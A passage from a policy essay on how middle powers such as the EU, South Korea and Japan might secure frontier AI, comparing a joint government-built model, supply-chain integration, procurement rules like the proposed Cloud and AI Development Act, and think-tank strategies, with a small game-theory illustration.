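Leicht mentions Airbus as a precedent. European governments backed it for decades, and it eventually overtook Boeing in deliveries. The American company General Electric supplied engines for its first airliner, the A300, even though Airbus was competing with American manufacturers. Nvidia might be just as willing to supply a foreign competitor. But aircraft models stay on sale for decades, which gave Airbus time to catch up, and the US government did not regard an airliner as a danger to national security.

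#### Depending on the country it is meant to replace

The project would need Washington's permission to buy chips. Leicht expects Nvidia to be interested, because it likes having many customers, although the project might have to buy out other customers' contracts to get enough chips. He expects the US government to be much less keen. It had just treated Fable 5 as too dangerous to sell to foreigners, so it would have little reason to help them build an equivalent it could not control. Leicht says the argument that export controls push a buyer to make its own chips applies to China but not to Europe, which would go without the chips.

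The engineers would also need American coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These agents already do much of the work inside frontier labs. A team without them would start slowly and fall further behind as its rivals' agents improved. Leicht suggests buying access early, perhaps from a lab that doesn't take the project seriously, and using it to build the project's own agent quickly. Under an order like the one in June, the project's foreign engineers would immediately lose access to the newest American models. Chinese open models are an alternative, but Leicht thinks they would make the task even harder.

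Leicht proposes that the coalition expand its supply of chipmaking equipment and memory and reserve it for the United States, in exchange for the right to buy some of the finished chips. If Washington refused, the coalition could limit supplies or threaten to sell to China. The joint model therefore depends on the suppliers' coalition, and above all on Japan and South Korea, which Leicht does not expect to join at the start. This supports guywj's case for forming the suppliers' coalition first, because if the suppliers cannot stay together long enough to win commercial access, they are unlikely to stay together through four years of American pressure over chips.

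The project might also benefit from low expectations. Leicht thinks that many people in Washington and San Francisco would expect it to fail like earlier attempts to catch up, and might not block the first shipments of chips. By the time they changed their minds, the data centres could be running. That seems optimistic, because officials in Washington would notice an order of three million chips.

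#### Why Leicht does not expect it to happen

Leicht says the plan is affordable, but that probably no finance ministry would happily buy its share. There is no clear way to earn the money back. American labs raise money from private investors, while this project would depend mostly on governments. It could sell its model to public bodies and to companies that distrust American suppliers, but he thinks Europe has had more trouble building successful software companies than big infrastructure. He would present the model to the participating countries as a strategic asset like a warplane, which nobody expects to make a profit.

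Washington could also punish members in ways unrelated to AI, such as imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence and support over Ukraine. Leicht admits that no AI policy can prevent this.

Political support also tends to arrive too late. When Leicht gave his estimate in June 2026, he said that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be scarcer, the labs further ahead and Washington more alert. By that reckoning, the price had reached about $600 billion by December. If governments needed another round of talks to agree on $600 billion, the project might cost $1 trillion by the time they agreed.

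He still thinks a country that wants to be certain of having frontier AI has no other choice. Every cheaper strategy is a bet, for example that Washington will stay reasonable or that good models will become cheap and common. He prefers to make several of those bets, but would change his mind if governments showed they were willing to pay and Washington either blocked compute-for-access deals or stopped chips from reaching allied data centres. Washington instead relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE in July 2026.

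## Mutual dependence, useless allies and closed markets compared

Of the cheaper options, Leicht prefers supply-chain integration. Under this arrangement, the United States builds frontier models, its allies supply other things AI needs, and each side would lose by cutting the other off. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he warned that allies could easily end up in a worse position, either by becoming "sufficiently useless allies" with nothing to offer or by shutting American models out of their markets.

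### How to tell the outcomes apart

Three signs show which of these outcomes a country is heading towards: what it supplies, how much a cut-off would harm each side, and which models its firms can use.

| | Supply-chain integration | Useless ally | Closed market |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ally supplies | Things US AI companies would struggle to replace | Little they need | Varies, but its factories fall behind without good models |
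| Cost of a cut-off to the ally | High | High | Low, because its firms hardly use the models |
| Cost of a cut-off to the US | High | Low | Falls as the ally's industry weakens |
| Models the ally's firms can use | The same as US firms | The same, for as long as Washington allows it | Mostly weaker ones |

South Korea is the closest to integration. Its memory chips would be hard to replace, and its firms can buy American models, although nobody has guaranteed that they can keep doing so. A country that mainly sells services is more likely to become a useless ally, because AI agents may soon do the same work. Leicht mentions Singapore, Hong Kong and perhaps Britain as exposed in this way.

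A market can close without anyone planning it. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks.

### How an ally becomes useless

A government that takes AI seriously can still become a useless ally by spending its money on the wrong thing. Many governments want a national model, although *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that complete independence in AI is unrealistic for most countries.

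Leicht thinks the most dangerous position is to believe that such a model is catching up, because the plan fails slowly. A government invests a few hundred million, the developers report good progress, and the minister decides to wait another year. Whenever something alarming happens abroad, officials can say that the national project is working on it. Admitting failure would be embarrassing, so the project keeps using money and attention that could have gone to machine makers or hospitals that run drug trials.

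The cost also rises over time. Suppose the leading lab spends €10 billion this year and doubles its budget every year, and a national developer can stay a few months behind on a tenth of that. The developer would need €1 billion this year and €8 billion in the fourth year, for a four-year total of €15 billion. If most customers pay for the best model, the developer's revenue won't keep pace with its costs. Copying the leaders may also become harder, because Anthropic already limits the use of Fable 5 for frontier model research.

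Several projects of this kind were under way in 2026. South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project gives public support to competing groups of Korean companies. Brookings says their models are weaker than the best American and Chinese ones but impressive given the difference in resources. France's Mistral still develops models, but it has expanded into hosting other developers' models and relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money and customers.

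In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are computing centres funded with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The first should open around mid-2028. The combined €30 billion is about 5% of what Brookings expects five US companies to invest in 2026 alone.

None of this makes South Korea or the EU a useless ally. South Korea has not neglected its memory industry, and the EU's computing centres could run imported models if European ones disappoint. Leicht himself would allow limited support for national developers, as long as the government does not favour them over imports and ends the support if they keep losing money. A national model becomes a problem when a country builds it instead of things other countries would buy, or when the government protects it from competition.

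### How a market closes

Countries may close their markets to protect a national model. Leicht expects layoffs to create another reason, as politicians win votes by promising to keep AI companies out. He says these politicians might propose taxing AI use, requiring human involvement, or banning AI agents. He presents these policies as future temptations, not existing laws.

**Token taxes.** A token tax would charge firms for each unit of text their AI processes. Suppose a German insurer can handle a batch of claims for €100 with staff or €40 with AI agents, and a foreign rival uses agents. A 50% token tax raises the insurer's cost with agents to €60. A 200% tax raises it to €120, so the insurer keeps its staff and pays €100. Either way, the rival can still do the work for €40 and take the insurer's customers, unless the government taxes or blocks the rival too. The tax therefore creates demand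 for a second barrier, and with both in place under the 200% tax, German customers pay €100 for something that costs €40 elsewhere.

**Mandatory human involvement.** If a person has to spend five minutes approving each of 1,000 claims a day, the insurer needs more than ten full-time staff, however good its AI agents are. That may be worth paying for when the decision is to refuse a sick person's claim, but it makes less sense for a routine payment. EU data protection law generally lets people refuse important decisions made entirely by computer, and the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, but neither requires a person to approve every routine step.

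Strict rules on dismissal postpone layoffs until the protected firms fail, and they slow workers' move into jobs that AI does badly. Leicht's case for loosening the rules depends on there being enough of those jobs, which nobody can promise.

**Procurement barriers.** A government can also require its own offices to buy domestic products. In January 2026, France said its civil servants would switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to Visio, a French government tool, by 2027. Leicht mocks such software as hard to log in to. A weaker AI model could do more damage than a clumsy video tool, because it could make a whole hospital or tax office less effective.

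### The EU's measures in 2026

The EU has gone furthest in procurement. On 3 June 2026 it proposed a package that includes a new chips law, an open-source strategy, a plan for AI in energy and the Cloud and AI Development Act (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). According to Jahangir's *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (2026), the act would keep cloud companies that fail new EU criteria out of sensitive public work. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, Washington's order on Fable 5 nine days later made a stronger case for the act than any official document could have.

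The act would work roughly like this:

1. Every two years, each member state assesses how sensitive its public bodies' activities are. Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the rules apply to contracts of any size.
2. Each activity gets one of four assurance levels. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) explains that tourism marketing and general administration could use level 1 services, while health care, energy, defence and justice would need level 2, 3 or 4.
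3. Foreign companies can qualify for level 3 if the Commission recognises their country, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.
4. When public bodies buy cloud services or AI, they also have to consider "Union added value", meaning what the purchase contributes to Europe's own industry.

The act was still a proposal in November. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for its members, reports that several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, object for the opposite reason, because they expect the act to mostly preserve the status quo. One objection is that the stricter levels apply only to activities that help preserve public order, which leaves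 out ordinary administration.

As proposed, the act would not make the EU a closed market, because private firms could still use any model they liked. But Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) points out that the Commission could later require private companies classed as essential under EU cybersecurity law, such as large energy suppliers and hospitals, to assess their cloud providers in the same way. Frontier models mostly run on American clouds, so a strict rule about clouds could also restrict the use of those models. Developers could avoid this by letting a European cloud company host their models, if they trusted it to protect the models from theft.

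In June, EU member states gave final approval to simpler AI rules, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). But since August the Commission has also had the power to restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A government may have good reasons to keep out an unsafe model, but European firms would still lose access to it.

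The June package also aims to raise €120 billion for semiconductors, which could make Europe a more useful ally. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that most of the headline figures are targets for money the Commission hopes to attract.

### An illustration with two players

Economists use small games to show how two sides can get stuck in an outcome that neither wants. In this invented example, an ally decides whether to contribute to the American supply chain or withdraw from it, and the United States decides whether to keep access to its models open or restrict it. The first number in each pair is the value of the outcome to the ally, and the second is its value to the United States.

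| | US keeps access open | US restricts access |
|---|---|---|
| **Ally contributes** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ally withdraws** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the ally expects open access, contributing is worth 4 and withdrawing is worth 3, so it contributes. If it expects restrictions, contributing is worth 0 and withdrawing is worth 2, so it withdraws. The United States prefers open access if the ally contributes (4 against 3) and restrictions if the ally withdraws (2 against 1).

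The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, the ally contributes, access stays open and both get 4. In the other, the ally withdraws, Washington restricts access and both get 2. Both sides prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second.

Let p be the ally's estimate of the chance that access stays open. Contributing is worth 4p on average, and withdrawing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so the ally should contribute only if p is above two-thirds. By the same method, the United States should keep access open if it thinks the chance that the ally will contribute is above one-half. Its threshold is lower because it has less to lose from being wrong.

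Small changes to the numbers show what different policies could do:

- **A fallback model.** If a weaker model from a trusted country raises the ally's payoff under restrictions from 0 to 1 when it contributes, the ally needs a chance of only one-half. A modest national or European model can therefore support integration by making it less risky.
- **A product that is hard to replace.** If restricting a contributing ally is worth only 2 to the United States instead of 3, Washington should keep access open at any chance above one-third.
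- **Supplies without access.** If Washington can restrict access and still get everything the ally makes, that outcome might be worth 5 to it. It would then restrict access whatever the ally did. The ally would know this and withdraw, leaving only the bad outcome.

The last case is the main reason to doubt Leicht's optimism. South Korea sells memory chips to the United States, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports at American request, but neither got a guarantee of model access. Leicht is counting on Washington to respond rationally to allies that contribute, but an American official might see no reason to offer guarantees in return for help the United States already receives.

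If the ally builds its factory first and Washington then decides, Washington prefers to keep access open, because its payoff is 4 rather than 3. But a factory may last twenty years, or five presidential terms. If each term has an 80% chance of keeping access open, and restrictions become permanent once they start, access would be open only 54% of the time on average. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so an ally could be right not to build even if it trusts the current president.

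### The case for keeping some distance

Some Europeans think the risk of a cut-off justifies partly closing their markets. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls technology dependence "a strategic liability" for Europe. If a country's hospitals and power grid never come to rely on American models, Washington can't threaten to disrupt them by cutting off access.

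How much closure this justifies depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose that relying completely on American models gains a country 10 a year, and a cut-off would cost it 30. Keeping essential services on weaker models of its own reduces the gain to 9 and the cost of a cut-off to 10. Closing the whole market reduces the gain to 4 and the cost of a cut-off to zero. Protecting essential services is then worthwhile if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5%, while closing the whole market makes sense only if it is above 50%. These numbers are invented, but wherever a few essential systems account for most of the damage, protecting them should be worthwhile at a much lower risk than closing the whole market.

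Heavy use of American models also gives a country some protection. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more an AI company would lose by cutting them off. This protection is weaker while compute is scarce, because the company could sell the same capacity to Americans.

#### Brookings: modular sovereignty

Brookings proposes a middle course called modular sovereignty. Countries would share whatever needs large scale, such as training runs, data centres and testing, and each would keep control over how it uses the results. They would still buy American products and use Chinese open models where these are safe and cheap. The aim is to have enough alternatives that no single supplier can dictate terms.

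Its most practical idea is to use government purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 2% of that to a joint programme would provide €40 billion a year, four times the public money in the gigafactory tender. Signed orders would help companies borrow, and early use would produce the operating data that industrial AI needs. Japanese and South Korean companies could bid for European contracts, and European companies could bid for Japanese and South Korean ones. But much of the €2 trillion goes on things like roads and medicines, so €40 billion would be a large share of what governments could plausibly spend on AI and robots.

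Brookings acknowledges several obstacles. The effort would need several hundred billion dollars, while current plans could supply tens of billions. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, although they allow exceptions for security. Washington might also attach conditions to chip exports. In a draft letter from August, the State Department objected to "duplicative initiatives", which could include a group like this one.

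The proposal also needs somebody to be in charge. Airbus had firm orders from customers and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings suggests starting small, with a first project based on Japan's Noetra. Noetra plans a robotics model for around fiscal year 2030, so the programme would offer no protection for several years.

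Modular sovereignty would support integration if it strengthened industries that the United States also needs, but it would lead towards a closed market if governments had to buy the group's products even when they were clearly worse. Governments could guard against this by favouring a domestic supplier only if its system passed the same performance test as the imported one.

#### Chatham House: four approaches

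Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) does not recommend one strategy for everyone. It sets out four:

| Approach | What the country does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize | Concentrates on one or two parts of the supply chain | Netherlands | Has to guess which parts will matter |
| Align | Commits to one superpower | UAE | Has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change |
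| Share | Pools money, rules and purchasing with other countries | EU | Members have to agree, and most still depend on US cloud companies |
| Hedge | Combines suppliers from several countries | Japan | Needs a lot of expertise and may make every supplier suspicious |

Specializing leads most directly to mutual dependence. Aligning carries a greater risk of becoming a useless ally because, according to Chatham House, a country that aligns avoids the expense of finding its own niche. It should therefore bargain while it still has something to offer, such as land or energy.

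Hedging is the hardest strategy to keep up. An office that builds its work around one company's software gradually becomes unable to switch to another supplier, even if the law allows it to. Chatham House therefore wants governments to require systems that work with several suppliers, and to negotiate a replacement before they need one. Most countries could combine hedging with specializing. Chatham House concludes that none of the four strategies guarantees full sovereignty.

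### Importing frontier AI

Leicht and Ball think countries should put more effort into using American models than into finding alternatives. They warn that countries will fail by "closing their borders to a global phenomenon" or by waiting for a national model that never arrives.

In his own essay, Leicht gives three reasons why second-best models may not be enough. Firms with weaker models could lose customers to firms with better ones. Government offices could receive more AI-written applications and legal challenges than they can process. Attackers may get near-frontier models through theft or open release, so defenders need tools at least as good.

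He does not think ordinary subscriptions are a safe way to import something so important, because AI companies often change their prices and products. He wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with several developers. These would cover the government's own use, set minimum terms for contracts with private firms, and could include compute-for-access deals.

This advice also suits American AI companies, and Leicht has co-written a proposal for a US programme to export AI to allies, but it could still be good advice. Leicht and Brookings both want to keep American suppliers and have fallbacks for the most sensitive systems. They differ mainly over whether governments should use their purchasing to build up alternatives. Whether they should depends on how much worse those alternatives are and whether the gap is growing.

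### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment published four scenarios in October 2026 that start from this uncertainty. One variable is how fast frontier AI improves. The other is the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and open or cheap ones. The scenario they call Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large gap, and the names of the other three suggest this arrangement:

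| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, a few American companies pull ahead because they have far more compute and have learned to stop others from copying their models. China falls further behind, partly because of US export controls. New models have stronger military and cyber abilities than Mythos, so American security agencies want to limit who gets them. Allied governments may get some access, but the public gets much less. A middle power's best protection is to supply something that would make Washington reluctant to cut it off.

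The three Carnegie researchers think such chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. The two variables help explain why. If the premium is large, leverage helps countries secure access. If it is small, countries can get good models without much bargaining. But those models still need chips, memory and machines, so the owner of a scarce input can earn a lot.

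A national model is useful in fewer scenarios. If the premium is small, a country can use someone else's open model at little cost. If the premium is large, the national model is probably too weak to be more than an emergency fallback. Adopting AI widely helps in all four scenarios, but in Chokepoint World it also makes a cut-off more damaging.

The size of the premium also matters in the two-player example. If open models were good enough to raise the contributing ally's payoff under restrictions from 0 to 2, the ally would be at least as well off contributing as not contributing, whatever Washington did. The useless-ally trap is therefore mainly a danger when the premium is large.

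The researchers warn that the two variables affect each other and that the world may move from one scenario to another. Their advice on chokepoints is also hard to follow, because a position like ASML's takes decades to build and a change in technology could make any one product unnecessary. A country without such a position is more likely to gain by improving an industry it already has than by trying to build a chokepoint from nothing. Where the right choice is unclear, the researchers advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and prepare for the most dangerous scenarios.

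### Cyberattacks, jobs and tax

Even in the best of the three outcomes, an ally would face the harms that worried Leicht. Supplying the AI industry reduces some of these harms but only helps cover the cost of others.

Exporting machine tools or memory helps a country defend against cyberattacks only if it leads to early access to models that find software flaws. So far, developers and Washington have cared more about a customer's security than about its country's exports. Export income can pay for engineers to fix the flaws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that middle powers were stronger in earlier cyber crises when they worked together. A closed market leaves a country most vulnerable, because foreign attackers can use models that its defenders cannot.

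Factories with good AI models may stay competitive and keep their workers, but a young programmer who loses a job in Seoul is unlikely to find one making memory chips. Leicht would compensate such workers, but he thinks the usual methods, such as a guaranteed wage until retirement, suit a 55-year-old better than a 23-year-old who wants a career. He suggests paying firms to keep hiring juniors, in the hope that these workers learn to do things AI cannot. Some of that money would go to firms that would have hired them anyway, and nobody knows whether the skills they learn will last.

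Participation helps most with tax, because it gives a government profits to tax at home. Leicht opposes taxing AI use and would instead raise corporate tax, which brings in revenue wherever in the supply chain the profits appear. Companies can move their profits abroad, but he argues that firms run by AI agents need data centres, which are harder to move than a head office. He also wants allies to agree on a minimum rate of perhaps 10–15%. Many countries already apply a 15% minimum to large multinationals. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from parts of it, but a country can still apply the minimum to profits those groups make on its territory.

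South Korea shows how much tax a successful supplier can collect. Its income tax on wages raised about 61 trillion won in 2024, and its finance ministry expects corporate tax revenue to rise by roughly twice that amount between 2025 and 2027. If AI agents took over a large part of office work while memory prices stayed high, corporate tax could replace a lot of the lost wage tax. But if memory prices fell at the same time, revenue from both taxes would fall.
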